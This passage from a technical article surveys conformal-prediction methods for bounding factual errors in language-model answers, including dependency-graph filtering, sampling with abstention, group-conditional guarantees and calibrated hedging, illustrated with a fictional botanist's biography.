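GPT-4 wrote the solutions to the competition problems, and the newer GPT-4o drew the graphs. The filter reached 90% coherent factuality while keeping close to 80% of the claims, and 85% coherent factuality while keeping nearly 90% of them. Mohri and Hashimoto's filter missed its targets when judged by coherent factuality. At the 90% target, 64% of the error-free outputs from either filter contained the correct final answer, so about a third stopped before reaching it.

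A simple chain, in which every claim relies on all the claims before it, kept fewer claims at most targets. In the moss example, a chain would make the weight of the trays depend on the false storage cost. Surprisingly, on ten problems GPT-4o's graphs kept more claims than ideal graphs drawn by people. GPT-4o also drew arrows from false steps to the steps built on them. An ideal graph doesn't need these arrows, but they help the filter delete a mistake together with its consequences.

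Rubin-Toles and colleagues then gave the filtered solutions back to the model and asked it to complete them. A completed solution counted as correct only if all the new reasoning was correct.

| Target error rate of the filter | Errors without filtering | Errors after completing coherent claims | Errors after completing independently filtered claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28% | 10% | 26% |
| 10% | 28% | 10.9% | 16.6% |
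| 15% | 28% | 14% | 18.8% |

The completed solutions improve most when the model starts from coherent claims, perhaps because it can follow and build on them. But the filter's guarantee doesn't cover the completed text. With a 5% error target, 10% of the completed solutions contained an error, so the completion step must have introduced at least roughly half of these errors.

The method depends on a usable graph. All of the first ten graphs from GPT-4o met the formal conditions, but only four of the first ten from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B did. GPT-4o also struggled with long solutions with many claims. For biographies, the graphs were meaningless and contained loops, because facts such as being born in Hungary and studying mosses don't follow from each other. Labellers may also disagree about what follows from what, because a step that is obvious to a mathematician may need explaining to a schoolchild.

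When the target error rate is low, the filter can delete most of an answer. Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng (2026), in *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality*, found that with hand-made scores it removed up to 60% of the true claims when the target was below 10%. They trained a scorer to keep as many true claims as possible, using a smoothed version of the whole filtering procedure. They then put the trained scorer into the original filter, so the guarantee still holds. Retention rose by up to 141% on competition mathematics and 61% on FELM.

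*Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning with Valid Factuality Control for Large Language Models* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the graph filter did worse on a question-answering dataset, where it kept only 17% of the claims on average and removed every claim from many answers. Their alternative is to calibrate when the model stops writing. After each step, a trained scorer estimates the risk that the reasoning so far contains an error, and the system stops before the estimate crosses a calibrated limit. A penalty for each added claim is meant to keep the estimate from falling as the answer grows. Because each step relies only on earlier ones, stopping early never leaves a step without its support, but it loses everything that would have come later. In the moss example, stopping before the false cost would lose the correct tray weight.

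### Choosing among whole answers

Deleting steps from a wrong solution doesn't make it right, so if some of the model's attempts solve the problem, showing one of those would be more useful. In *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues calibrate which whole answers a system may show, without changing their text.

A second language model scores each claim on the assumption that all the claims before it are correct. The score of the whole answer is the product of these stepwise scores:

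*S* = *s*₁ × *s*₂ × … × *s*ₖ.

MACI's product of scores equals the chance that all the claims are true only if the scores are exact probabilities and the claims are independent. Stepwise scores remove the need for independence, but they aren't exact probabilities either, so the threshold τ still has to come from calibration.

For each question, the system draws several answers, discards those with a product below τ, and picks one of the rest at random. On a hard question, no answer may pass. The researchers therefore add an abstention option such as "I don't know", which always passes and always counts as correct. It has a fixed weight β, and the sampled answers share the remaining 1 − β. If a fraction *q* of the sampled answers pass, the chance of abstaining is

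β/(β + (1 − β) × *q*).

With β = 0.1 and 20 sampled answers, the system abstains 10% of the time if all 20 pass, 31% if five pass, and always if none do.

To calibrate τ, the developer draws and labels the same number of answers for every calibration question. If a fraction *w* of the sampled answers pass and contain an error, the chance of showing a wrong answer to that question is

*H* = (1 − β) × *w*/(β + (1 − β) × *q*).

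When five of 20 answers pass and one of the five is wrong, *H* is 13.8%. If a slightly higher threshold removes one correct answer, *H* rises to 16.1%. For each threshold, the developer therefore replaces *H* with its highest value at that threshold or any stricter one, and chooses τ with the usual rule for conformal risk control.

This calibration requires many labels. In the biography experiment, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 labelled the claims in 12,640 biographies, 20 for each of 632 calibration questions. The guarantee is exact when the system chooses among a fixed number of sampled answers. For a system that keeps sampling until an answer passes, Emmenegger and colleagues prove the guarantee only in the limit, as the number of calibration answers per question grows. When they stopped after 50 attempts and counted every failed search as an error, the system missed strict targets with very small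 values of β but met them with values of 0.1 and 0.2.

They compared the method with their own version of Mohri and Hashimoto's filter, which deleted whole sentences. They generated the answers with Llama 3.3 70B. Both methods met their error targets on biographies and on mathematics problems.

On mathematics, choosing whole answers was clearly more useful than filtering. Once the target for error-free answers reached 60%, the filter produced incomplete solutions at very high rates. The sampling method lost less, and among the solutions it showed, the share that reached the correct final answer rose as the target became stricter.

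GPT-5.4 rated the biographies that the sampling method showed as more complete and helpful than the filtered ones. When abstentions were included, filtering scored higher because GPT-5.4 rated a heavily cut biography above none. The biographies that the sampling method showed were also slightly more likely to contain errors. Filtering spreads its deletions over all the answers, while sampling abstains on the people the model has the least information about. Abstentions count as correct, so a method that abstains more can have errors in a larger share of the answers it shows and still meet the target error rate.

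### Correcting steps during writing

A system can also replace a faulty step as soon as it appears. In *Though Language Models Err While They Strive*, Mo, Tan and Zhang (2026) check each new step of a scientific explanation before the model continues. Fixed rules catch violations of laws such as conservation of energy, a language model judges whether the step makes sense, and another check compares the text with equations and images. If the highest of the three risk scores exceeds a threshold, the system discards the step and resumes from the last one that passed.

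The researchers report 50.1% accuracy on PhyX, a set of physics problems with images, compared with 45.8% for GPT-4. They also report that 91.7% of the output was scientifically valid, up from 76.8%. At a 90% target, they kept 80% of the claims, compared with 65% for independent filtering.

These figures are weak evidence for the method. Mo and colleagues say they built the system on Doubao, so some of its gain over GPT-4 may come from the underlying model. A version without the dependency graph did better than the full system, with 53.1% accuracy and 92.1% validity. On competition mathematics, they report the full system's accuracy as both 48.9% and 47.9%, far below the 71.2% they report for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

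The theoretical guarantee is also doubtful. One proof assumes that every step that passes the checks is correct. The coverage theorem assumes exchangeability, which would hold only if the same correction process, with the same threshold, had produced the calibration texts.

Retrying changes the error rate because it gives the checker more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a checker passes every correct step and 10% of wrong ones. If the model gets a step right 70% of the time, 4% of the steps that pass are wrong. If the model gets a harder step right only 10% of the time, repeated attempts will eventually produce one that passes, but it will be wrong 47% of the time. Calibration on texts written without retries would miss this effect.

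### Errors that rewriting adds

Merging claims into prose, completing a filtered solution and regenerating a rejected step all produce text that the original filter never checked, so a developer who wants a guarantee for the finished text has to calibrate on finished texts.

One way is to fix the filter in advance, so that each calibration answer has to be completed only once, and then use conformal prediction to decide whether to show the completed answer or abstain. If 10% of the completed solutions contain an error, as in the experiment with coherent claims, the detector has to catch half of the flawed ones to bring the any-error rate down to 5%.

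Rewriting can also cause problems before filtering, because a splitter often rewrites a claim to make sense on its own and may add facts. "She took her doctorate in Vienna" might become "The Hungarian-born botanist Ilona Varga took her doctorate in Vienna". A checker would then have to reject the whole claim even if only the birthplace were wrong. *Molecular Facts* (2024) found unnecessary extra facts in 9.6% of the claims rewritten with a simple prompt and in 1.7% of those rewritten with another method.

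### True claims without their qualifications

The filter can also delete qualifications from a biography, as it deleted the leaflet's warning about blood thinners. Suppose a biography correctly says that Varga became director of a botanical garden (score 0.90) and that she resigned after three weeks (0.50). A cut-off of 0.70 removes the second claim, so the reader will probably assume she stayed much longer.

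*RCMN* (2026), a study of public discourse, calls a message misleading to the extent that the interpretation it encourages differs from the one the evidence supports, whether or not its statements are literally true. It lists leaving out relevant context as one way to mislead. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) examines facts from news articles that go missing when several language models discuss them. It warns that losing caveats or counterevidence can make the remaining facts misleading, even when a fair amount of the content survives.

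Coherent factuality doesn't solve this problem. Varga's resignation depends on her having been director, so the filter would never keep the resignation without the appointment. But it can keep the appointment and drop the resignation.

New information can invalidate an everyday inference but not a mathematical deduction. A reader who knows about Varga's appointment may reasonably infer that she ran the garden for some time, but not after learning about the resignation. Rubin-Toles and colleagues rule this out in their graphs by assuming that a claim that follows from some facts still follows when more true facts are added.

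A developer could add an arrow in the other direction, so that the filter keeps both claims or neither. The filter then can't drop a qualification and keep the fact it qualifies, but it may remove a well-supported fact because a detail attached to it is doubtful. At a cut-off of 0.70, the biography would no longer mention the garden. *TriQua* (2026) uses a related representation for checking facts, which attaches details such as context, cause and sequence to the fact they qualify.

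## Guarantees for each kind of question

A filter can meet its target over all questions and still do badly on one kind of question. Suppose that 80% of questions are easy and have an any-error rate of 2% after filtering, while the other 20% are hard and have a rate of 32%. The overall rate is

0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 32% = 8%,

which is within a 10% target. But someone who asks only hard questions gets a false claim in almost a third of the answers, and this fifth of the questions produces four-fifths of all the errors.

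Tests of filters with a single cut-off show a milder version of this pattern. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues, 2026) calibrated such a filter on answers about eight kinds of subject, aiming for 80% of filtered answers to be free of false claims. On answers from Google's open model Gemma-3 12B, the filter reached 88% for films but only 65% for artworks. When Noh and colleagues ran Mohri and Hashimoto's filter on biographies with the same target, it reached 85% for people whose Wikipedia pages get many views and 74% for people whose pages get few.

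### Why no filter can protect every question

Ideally, the error rate would be at most α for each individual question, whatever mistakes the model makes. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) explain why no useful method can promise this in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*. They cite proofs by Vovk (2012) and by Lei and Wasserman (2014) about numerical predictions, such as how far a patient's blood pressure will fall. The proofs show that a method with this guarantee must give ranges of infinite expected width, which is equivalent to a claim filter returning an empty answer.

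The reasoning is similar for claims. Suppose that none of the calibration questions is about Ilona Varga, and compare two possible worlds that are identical except that most of the model's claims about her are true in the first and all of them are false in the second. The calibration set is the same in both worlds, so the filter treats the Varga answer the same way. In the second world only an empty answer is free of error, so a filter that meets a 10% limit must delete everything at least 90% of the time. It must then do the same in the first world, even though most of the claims there are true. This applies to every question too rare to appear in the calibration set.

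A developer can avoid this conclusion by assuming that similar questions have similar error rates. Labelled answers about other botanists are then evidence about the error rate on questions about Varga, but the guarantee depends on how accurate that assumption is.

Barber and colleagues also examined a weaker goal, an error rate of at most α in *every* group that makes up at least a share δ of all questions. A strict overall limit achieves this, because if at most αδ of all answers contain an error, a group of size δ has an error rate of at most α even if every error falls in it. With α = 0.1 and groups as small as a tenth of all questions, the overall limit has to be 1%. They proved that no method does substantially better. This is because the groups can be arbitrary, so one might consist of exactly the questions on which the filter fails, plus enough others to make up a tenth.

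### One cut-off per group

Guarantees are easier to obtain when the developer names the groups in advance. The simplest method, Mondrian conformal prediction, sorts the calibration answers by group and applies the usual conformal formula to each group separately. A new answer in any group then contains a false claim with probability at most α.

In the example above, the cut-off for hard questions would rise until at most 10% of their answers contained an error. Easy questions have an error rate of 2%, far below the limit, so their cut-off could fall and their answers would keep more text. The overall error rate might rise from 8% to nearly 10%.

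Every group needs its own labels. With eight groups of 100 biographies and a dozen claims in each biography, someone would have to check 9,600 claims.

The groups also can't overlap. Varga is a woman, a scientist and Hungarian-born, and a developer may want a guarantee for each of these groups. Separating every combination of two sexes, ten professions and twenty countries would create 400 groups, which would need 40,000 labelled biographies at 100 each. The filter could instead calibrate the three groups separately and use the strictest of their cut-offs for Varga. This is safe but deletes more claims than necessary.

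### Groups that overlap

*Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) handles overlapping groups by setting all the cut-offs together. Each question's cut-off is a base amount plus an adjustment for every group the question belongs to. For Varga, the base might be 0.70, with 0.10 added for little-known people and 0.02 subtracted for scientists, giving a cut-off of 0.78. This removes the false claim about Vienna, which scored 0.74.

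Quantile regression finds these amounts by minimizing the total penalty over the calibration answers. Each answer's penalty depends on the difference between the cut-off it receives and its safe cut-off. With α = 0.1, the penalty is 0.9 times the difference if the cut-off is too low and 0.1 times the difference if it is too high. For a single cut-off, the total is lowest at the 90th percentile of the safe cut-offs, where a slight increase would lower the penalty for the one answer in ten above it by as much as it raised the combined penalty for the other nine. With adjustments for groups, the same balance has to hold in each group. If more than 10% of the answers about scientists had safe cut-offs above the ones they received, a larger adjustment for scientists would lower the total.

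The regression must also allow for the new answer, as the "+ 1" does in the ordinary formula. Gibbs and colleagues add the new answer to the regression with a guess at its safe cut-off. They then use the highest guess that is no higher than the cut-off the regression gives in return. With *m* groups and no ties, a new answer in group *G* satisfies

1 − α ≤ P(no false claim, given *G*) ≤ 1 − α + *m*/((*n* + 1) × P(*G*)).

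With 999 calibration answers, ten groups and α = 0.1, the error rate in a group that makes up 20% of questions is between 5% and 10%. For a group that makes up 1%, the last term is 1, so the upper limit is uninformative and the filter may delete every claim. Because groups can overlap, each combination of groups doesn't need its own calibration set, but small groups still require many labels.

The adjustments can also depend on a quantity, such as how often people view someone's Wikipedia page. Let *f* be any weighting of questions that is never negative and that the chosen features can express as a weighted sum. If "error" is 1 for an answer with a false claim and 0 otherwise, the guarantee is

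E[*f*(question) × (error − α)] ≤ 0.

If *f* is 1 inside a group and 0 outside it, the inequality is the guarantee for that group. If it held for every possible *f*, it would be a guarantee for each single question, which is impossible. The developer's choice of features determines how close the guarantee comes to this. The inequality also covers any change in the mix of questions that one of these weightings describes.

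The stronger guarantee can produce larger prediction sets, which in a claim filter mean shorter answers. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) tested the method on other prediction tasks and reported sets much larger than the best possible ones, partly because of the conditional guarantee.

### Better scores under the same guarantee

Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, applied this approach to claim filters. They had GPT-3.5-Turbo write 8,516 short biographies and let the cut-off vary smoothly with the number of page views. They tolerated up to three false claims per biography, because a stricter standard would have left little to say about obscure people. The varying cut-off kept the error rate close to the target in all five bands of page popularity, whereas with Mohri and Hashimoto's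 single cut-off the rate depended on popularity. The filter kept more claims about famous people and fewer about obscure ones.

Cherian and colleagues also trained the score to keep more claims. They combined four existing scores and adjusted their weights step by step. The four scores were agreement between repeated answers, the model's stated probability, the probability the model gives to the word "true", and the claim's position in the answer.

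Adjusting the weights is difficult because each change alters the calibration answers' safe cut-offs, which in turn move the cut-off for a new answer. But a quantile regression with *d* parameters normally passes exactly through *d* of the calibration points, and a small change in the weights doesn't change which points those are. The program can therefore calculate how the cut-off moves by solving a small set of linear equations. It also replaces the abrupt choice between keeping and deleting a claim with a smooth curve, so that each adjustment has a slope to follow. The final calibration uses fresh data.

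On medical questions with a 10% error target, mean retention rose from 24% with the agreement score alone to 39%, so the gain comes from the three extra scores as well as the training.

Training against the conditional guarantee matters because a program that only has to meet an overall target can improve its results by concentrating its errors on hard cases. In a simulation, Cherian and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one that trains against the overall target. The earlier method's prediction ranges were narrower but wrong far too often where the data were most variable.

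### A level that adapts to the question

Even with better scores, a 90% guarantee can leave very little of an answer. Cherian and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-Turbo how often people need a shingles vaccine. Its answer covered the recommended age, the two doses, the interval between them and the advice to consult a healthcare provider. To guarantee with 90% probability that no false claim remained, Mohri and Hashimoto's filter had to remove nearly everything. The adaptive method kept almost the whole answer and issued a probability of 63% instead. (It also used the trained score, so the lower probability isn't the only reason it kept more.)

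In this method, the error level α depends on the question and its answer. On one part of the data, the developer runs the filter at many error levels and records, for each answer, the lowest level that keeps at least 70% of the claims. A regression then predicts this level from features such as the answer's length and average agreement score. In the medical experiment, the predicted α had to be between 0.1 and 0.5. On the remaining data, the developer runs the quantile regression again, using each answer's own α in its penalty.

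The issued probability comes with a guarantee, but the 70% is only a target, which most medical answers met. The probability is a form of hedging, since it shows readers how far to trust the text, but it applies to the filtered answer as a whole. If it is 63%, there is a 37% chance that at least one claim is false, and the reader doesn't know which.

### What the 63% means

Cherian and colleagues prove that the issued probabilities are calibrated within bands and groups the developer chose beforehand. For example, among new answers in one group with issued probabilities between 60% and 65%, the probability that an answer contains no false claim equals the average issued probability, so it also lies between 60% and 65%. This result averages over calibration sets as well as new questions. It doesn't imply that the answer about shingles has a 63% chance of containing no false claim, because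 the other answers in its band may be much safer or much riskier.

The bands have to be among the features of the regression. Without them, the theorem guarantees only that the average issued probability matches the overall share of answers that are free of error. Suppose a system issues 90% for half of its answers and 50% for the rest, and 70% of all answers are free of error. The averages match, but the true rate could be 70% in both halves, or even 50% in the first and 90% in the second. In a simulation without such features, Cherian and colleagues found that the issued probabilities were unrelated to the true ones. Adding α as a feature was enough to fix this.

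Their medical experiment used bands five points wide, and the issued probabilities closely followed the measured rates. It did not divide the bands by medical topic, so answers about vaccines could still have been less accurate than their stated probabilities implied. GPT-3.5-Turbo labelled a claim false if a reference answer didn't support it, and only 201 of the questions had reference answers of the highest standard, written by physicians.

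Noh and colleagues object that adaptive levels are unsuitable for high-stakes uses, which need a fixed guarantee. When they tuned the adaptive method to keep about as much of each biography as their own method, MACI, only 72% of the adaptive method's answers were free of error, compared with 90% of MACI's. Part of this gap probably comes from the scores, which MACI computed by combining three large models and the adaptive method computed by repeated sampling. The objection is strongest where nobody will act on the stated probability, such as when a program passes the text straight to patients without a doctor who could see "63%" and check the answer.

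### Other methods for groups

In *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, Liu and Wu (2024) tested 77 overlapping groups at once. They drew 8,541 people from Google queries and grouped them by attributes in the Wikidata database and pairs of those attributes. With a single cut-off, the overall error rate was almost exactly on target, but the rates within groups missed the target by up to ten percentage points on average.

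One of their remedies is patching. It starts from the common cut-off, finds the group that contributes most to the error, gives all its members a cut-off calibrated on that group, and repeats. A person in two groups gets whichever cut-off came last, so correcting one group can worsen the error in another. Their other remedy is a quantile regression that leaves out the new answer. Gibbs and colleagues found that this shortcut can miss its target badly even with fairly large samples. Both remedies brought the groups closer to the target in every setting. But Liu and Wu used a less cautious stopping rule than the proof for patching requires, so the proof does not guarantee their patching results.

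MACI goes back to one threshold per group, with groups that don't overlap. On medical questions with an 80% target, 79% to 80% of its answers were error-free in each of three groups defined by what the user wanted. With the regression method of Cherian and colleagues, the share ranged from 76% to 85%. Noh and colleagues attribute this wider range to the method's simple features, which they say can't capture such groups. However, the theorem would cover these three groups too if group membership were included as a feature, so the comparison shows how the method performs when the features leave them out.

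Rubashevskii and colleagues' method uses an embedding of the question, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so it needs no groups. They train a small neural network on part of the calibration data to predict from the embedding how strict the cut-off needs to be. The filter divides each claim's uncertainty score by this prediction, and ordinary conformal calibration on the rest of the data sets one cut-off for the divided scores. The table shows how far the share of error-free answers was from the 80% target, averaged over the eight kinds of subject.

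| Method | Uses the kind of subject | Mistral 7B: average gap | Gemma-3 12B: average gap | Gemma-3 12B: worst subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cut-off for all | no | 3.6 points | 6.5 points | 65% |
| Adjusted by embedding | no | 0.9 points | 0.9 points | 78% |
| One cut-off per subject | yes | 0.3 points | 0.5 points | 79% |
| Cherian and colleagues | yes | 1.6 points | 2.1 points | 81% |

The embedding method nearly matched the results of separate calibration without being given the subject. But its proof covers only the average over all questions, so a poor prediction could leave the results for some subjects as bad as before. Its results also varied more across random splits. The method of Cherian and colleagues has a larger average gap because it was too strict, with every subject above 80%. A developer may prefer a miss in that direction.

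*Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (Ye, Pan and Li, CVPR 2026) applies the regression of Gibbs and colleagues to whole answers. Its method, Conditional Factuality Control, guarantees that a set of sampled answers contains at least one correct one. To do this, it loosens its threshold on hard questions and shows more answers, whereas a claim filter would delete more claims.

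On school mathematics problems with a 95% target, a single threshold showed 4.7 answers on average and succeeded on 80% of the worst fifth of problems. The new method showed 2.4 answers and succeeded on 88%. A baseline that always showed one answer succeeded on 87% of its worst fifth and 96% overall, which makes the new method's result less impressive. The short sets also depend on trimming, which the theorem doesn't cover. On trivia questions with an 80% target, only 76% of the trimmed sets contained a correct answer. Ye and colleagues offer a certificate that holds with high probability for the particular calibration set, but it covers all questions together rather than each kind separately.

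### Who chooses the groups

In most of these methods, the developer decides which users get a guarantee. The developer may take some groups from the law, and Gibbs and colleagues mention race, gender and age. The filter also needs attributes that show which groups a new question belongs to. Wikidata supplies them for public figures, but a little-known botanist may have no entry.

A guarantee for each of two groups doesn't cover their overlap. Suppose half of all biographies are about women, half of each sex are scientists, and the error rates are as follows.

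| | Scientists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 20% | 0% |
| Men | 0% | 20% |

Exactly 10% of biographies contain an error in each of four groups (women, men, scientists and non-scientists), but the rate for female scientists is 20%. Adding pairs such as "female scientists" as groups, as Liu and Wu did, solves this problem for pairs but not for combinations of three attributes. Each added group also loosens the limit on how strict the filter can become.

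A filter that holds every group to the same error rate can still shorten some groups' answers more than others. If the model has learned less about women scientists, for example, a 10% limit for everyone makes their biographies shorter. An adaptive level would keep these biographies longer but give them a lower probability of being correct. The developer has to choose between the two, since calibration can't add to what the model has learned.

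Developers can learn groups that nobody thought of from the data. *Conformal Prediction with Learned Features* (2024) describes a method that finds useful groupings in the calibration data, and the embedding method has a similar purpose. Neither method can find a weakness that doesn't appear in the calibration data. A developer who discovers a badly served group while studying the calibration labels needs fresh labels before the usual proof applies to that group, as does a developer who tunes a detector on the calibration labels.

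The overall limit does give unforeseen groups some protection. If the overall error rate is 8%, no group containing a fifth of all questions can have a rate above 40%. Lowering that 40% limit to 10% without naming any groups would require an overall rate of 2%.

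## Hedging a claim instead of deleting it

When a filter deletes the claim that Varga earned her doctorate in Vienna, the reader learns nothing about her education, even though the model had a fairly likely answer. A system can instead weaken the claim by making it vaguer, giving it a probability, or adding a word such as "possibly".

Instead of deleting "born in 1942", a model can replace it with a vaguer claim, such as "born in the 1940s". A fact-checker can still label the vaguer claim true or false. The original claim implies the vaguer one, so the vaguer one is at least as likely to be true.

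A single case can't disprove a stated probability, such as "there is a 70% chance that Varga took her doctorate in Vienna", unless the probability is 0% or 100%. The 70% is wrong if the share of true claims among all those given 70% is clearly higher or lower than 70%. The 63% that Cherian and colleagues' method gave for the answer about shingles is the same kind of hedge, applied to a whole answer.

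"Possibly in Vienna" is harder to check. Taken literally, it is false only if something rules Vienna out, so adding "possibly" to every claim would bring the error rate close to zero. But graders may ignore the word. The grading instructions in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) count a hedged answer as wrong if it contradicts the reference answer. Under that rule, adding "possibly" doesn't change the error rate.

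### When a hedge is the best choice

Suppose that a true claim is worth 1 if the system asserts it and *h* if the system hedges it. A false claim costs *c* if asserted and *g* × *c* if hedged, and omitting a claim counts as zero. For a claim with a probability *p* of being true, the average values are

assert: *p* − (1 − *p*) × *c*

hedge: *p* × *h* − (1 − *p*) × *g* × *c*.

Hedging a claim is better than omitting it when the odds that it is true, *p*/(1 − *p*), exceed *cg*/*h*, and asserting it is better than hedging when the odds exceed *c*(1 − *g*)/(1 − *h*). With *h* = 0.6, *g* = 0.2 and *c* = 4, these limits are odds of 1.33 and 8, so the system should hedge when *p* is between about 0.57 and 0.89. Without the option to hedge, Chow's rule would set a single threshold at *p* = 0.8. Hedging therefore lets the system include claims with *p* between 0.57 and 0.8 that it would otherwise omit,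 but weakens claims between 0.8 and 0.89 that it would otherwise assert.

The table applies the rule to the Varga answer, treating the scores as probabilities.

| Claim | Score | Value if asserted | Value if hedged | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| botanist | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.53 | assert |
| born in Hungary | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.46 | assert |
| doctorate in Vienna (false) | 0.74 | −0.30 | 0.24 | hedge |
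| alpine mosses | 0.66 | −0.70 | 0.12 | hedge |
| gold medal (false) | 0.30 | −2.50 | −0.38 | omit |

The best choices are worth 1.61 in total, compared with 1.25 if the system can only assert or omit.

The lower limit is below the upper one only if *g* is less than *h*, so a useful hedge has to remove a larger share of the harm than of the value. If readers overlook the word "possibly", *g* and *h* are both 1 and the hedge does nothing. If readers discount every hedged claim by 40%, whether it is true or false, both are 0.6. The value of hedging then always lies between the values of asserting and omitting, so hedging is never the best choice.

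A vaguer claim has an extra advantage because it can be true when the original is false. Suppose "born in 1942" has a 50% chance of being true and "born in the 1940s" has a 95% chance. If the vaguer claim is worth 0.6 when true and −4 when false, its average value is 0.95 × 0.6 − 0.05 × 4 = 0.37. The average value is −1.5 for asserting "born in 1942" and −0.1 for "possibly born in 1942", with the same *h* and *g* as before.

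If the scores are not probabilities, a developer can calibrate two cut-offs instead. With the nine calibration answers from the earlier split conformal prediction example, α = 0.1 gives a cut-off of 0.88 and α = 0.4 gives 0.52. The system asserts claims above 0.88, hedges those between the two cut-offs and deletes the rest. A new answer then has at most a 10% chance of containing an unhedged false claim, and at most a 40% chance of containing any false claim, hedged or not. The user would read: "Ilona Varga was a botanist born in Hungary. She possibly took her doctorate in Vienna and possibly studied alpine mosses."

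### How readers understand hedging words

The values of *g* and *h* depend on what readers take a hedge to mean, and readers disagree most about "possible". The benchmark used in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) combines 20 studies of human readers. On average, these readers took "possible" to mean about 37%, but they split into one group near zero and another near 50%. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a survey of research on hedging, gives a range of 17% to 89% and an average of 42%. A table of human readings in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) lists the word at 60%.

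Studies assign different probabilities even to a common word like "likely". The figure is 80% in that table and about 66% in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which lists 115 expressions compiled from earlier research.

How people interpret a hedge also depends on the event it describes. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, people take the same expression to mean a higher probability when the event is common. If two events are equally common, they take it to mean a higher probability for the one with more severe consequences. A reader may therefore think a "possible" fatal side effect is more likely than an equally common "possible" mild one.

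Language models also read hedges, for example when they summarise each other's text. Petridis and colleagues asked 19 models to turn 11 expressions of uncertainty into probabilities. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do but generally gave higher numbers, including about 51% for "possible". A model that converts another model's hedge into a percentage may therefore make the claim look more certain than a human reader would take it to be.

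### Whether models' hedges match their accuracy

A hedge also helps little if the model chooses it badly. Duan and colleagues prompted models to use hedging phrases, then found the probability for each phrase that best predicted whether the answers were correct. For GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, answering science questions, "almost certain" corresponded to 0.68, compared with 0.92 for human readers. "Very likely" corresponded to 0.36, compared with 0.85.

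Some of these numbers probably rest on very few examples, since "likely" came out at exactly zero, and "can", "very likely" and "reasonable to assume" all got the same value to three decimal places. The overall mismatch is clearer. On school mathematics problems, ranking GPT-4o's answers by the human meanings of its hedges separated right from wrong worse than chance (AUROC 0.41), while ranking them by the fitted numbers reached about 0.6.

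A model could use hedges differently from people and still use them consistently. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested whether models do this, using 13 models and 11 datasets. They measured a model's confidence in a sentence by how rarely the model contradicted it in repeated answers, then averaged this confidence over all the sentences containing a given hedge. For GPT-5, these averages differed from the model's confidence in new sentences by 0.11 on the same task and 0.26 on other tasks.

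Most models seemed to rank their hedges consistently across tasks, but much of that consistency came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan left out unhedged sentences, the rank correlation between tasks fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. For these models, whether a sentence is hedged is more informative than whether the hedge is "possibly" or "probably".

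Prompting a model to reflect on its own uncertainty can help it word claims as decisively as its confidence warrants. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) scores how closely wording and confidence match for each claim, and its prompts improved this score by up to 61%. But a model that flatly states the same mistake in every sample gets a perfect score, so a high score doesn't ensure accuracy.

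Another option is to restrict the model's choice of words. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) trains models on hedges from a table that matches confidence levels with people's average interpretation of each phrase. A claim filter could use such a table after calibrating its scores, though the averages would still hide disagreements between readers.

### Linguistic calibration

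Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, judge hedges by their effect on the reader. After reading a text, a person assigns probabilities to the possible answers to a related question. The model is *linguistically calibrated* for that reader if answers the reader considers, say, 40% likely are right 40% of the time. This definition covers hedges expressed as numbers, words or lists of alternatives, and doesn't require a fixed meaning for words like "possibly".

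Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, was trained in two stages. In the first, it wrote many paragraphs on the same topic, and a stronger model summarised them, stating how confident to be in each claim based on how often it appeared. The small model learned to imitate these summaries. In the second, a program standing in for the reader made a forecast from each new paragraph, and the small model's reward was the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the correct answer.

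This reward is highest on average when the forecast probabilities match how often the answers are right. If there are two possible answers and the one the paragraph supports is right 70% of the time, a forecast of 70% for that answer gets an average reward of −0.61, while a forecast of 95% gets −0.93.

The trained model led to much better calibrated forecasts than versions trained only for factual accuracy, with similar or better accuracy. Tests with human readers confirmed this on trivia questions. The improvement carried over to biographies, which the model was not trained on. In one biography, the model gave 75% confidence to the claim that the engineer Rory Byrne had been a chief designer for Formula 1 teams such as Ferrari and McLaren. But the method offers no guarantee for new questions. Band and colleagues also attribute part of the accuracy on biographies to the model's less precise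 claims.

### Conformal Linguistic Calibration

Jiang and colleagues use this loss of precision deliberately, and calibrate how vague an answer has to be. They treat a claim as the set of possible worlds in which it is true, much as Mohri and Hashimoto treat a text as the set of statements that imply it.

Suppose a user asks where Varga earned her doctorate, and 100 sampled answers name Vienna 70 times, Budapest 20 times, and Graz and Berlin five times each. A language model groups answers with the same meaning, and the system starts with the most common group, Vienna. It then adds the other groups in order of similarity to those already included, so Graz may come before Budapest even though it is less common. At each step, a language model writes a claim that covers the included answers and excludes the others.

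| Sampled answers the claim must cover | Claim about the doctorate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| up to 70 | in Vienna | false |
| 71 to 75 | in an Austrian city | false |
| 76 to 95 | in a city in Austria or Hungary | true |
| 96 to 100 | in a Central European city | true |

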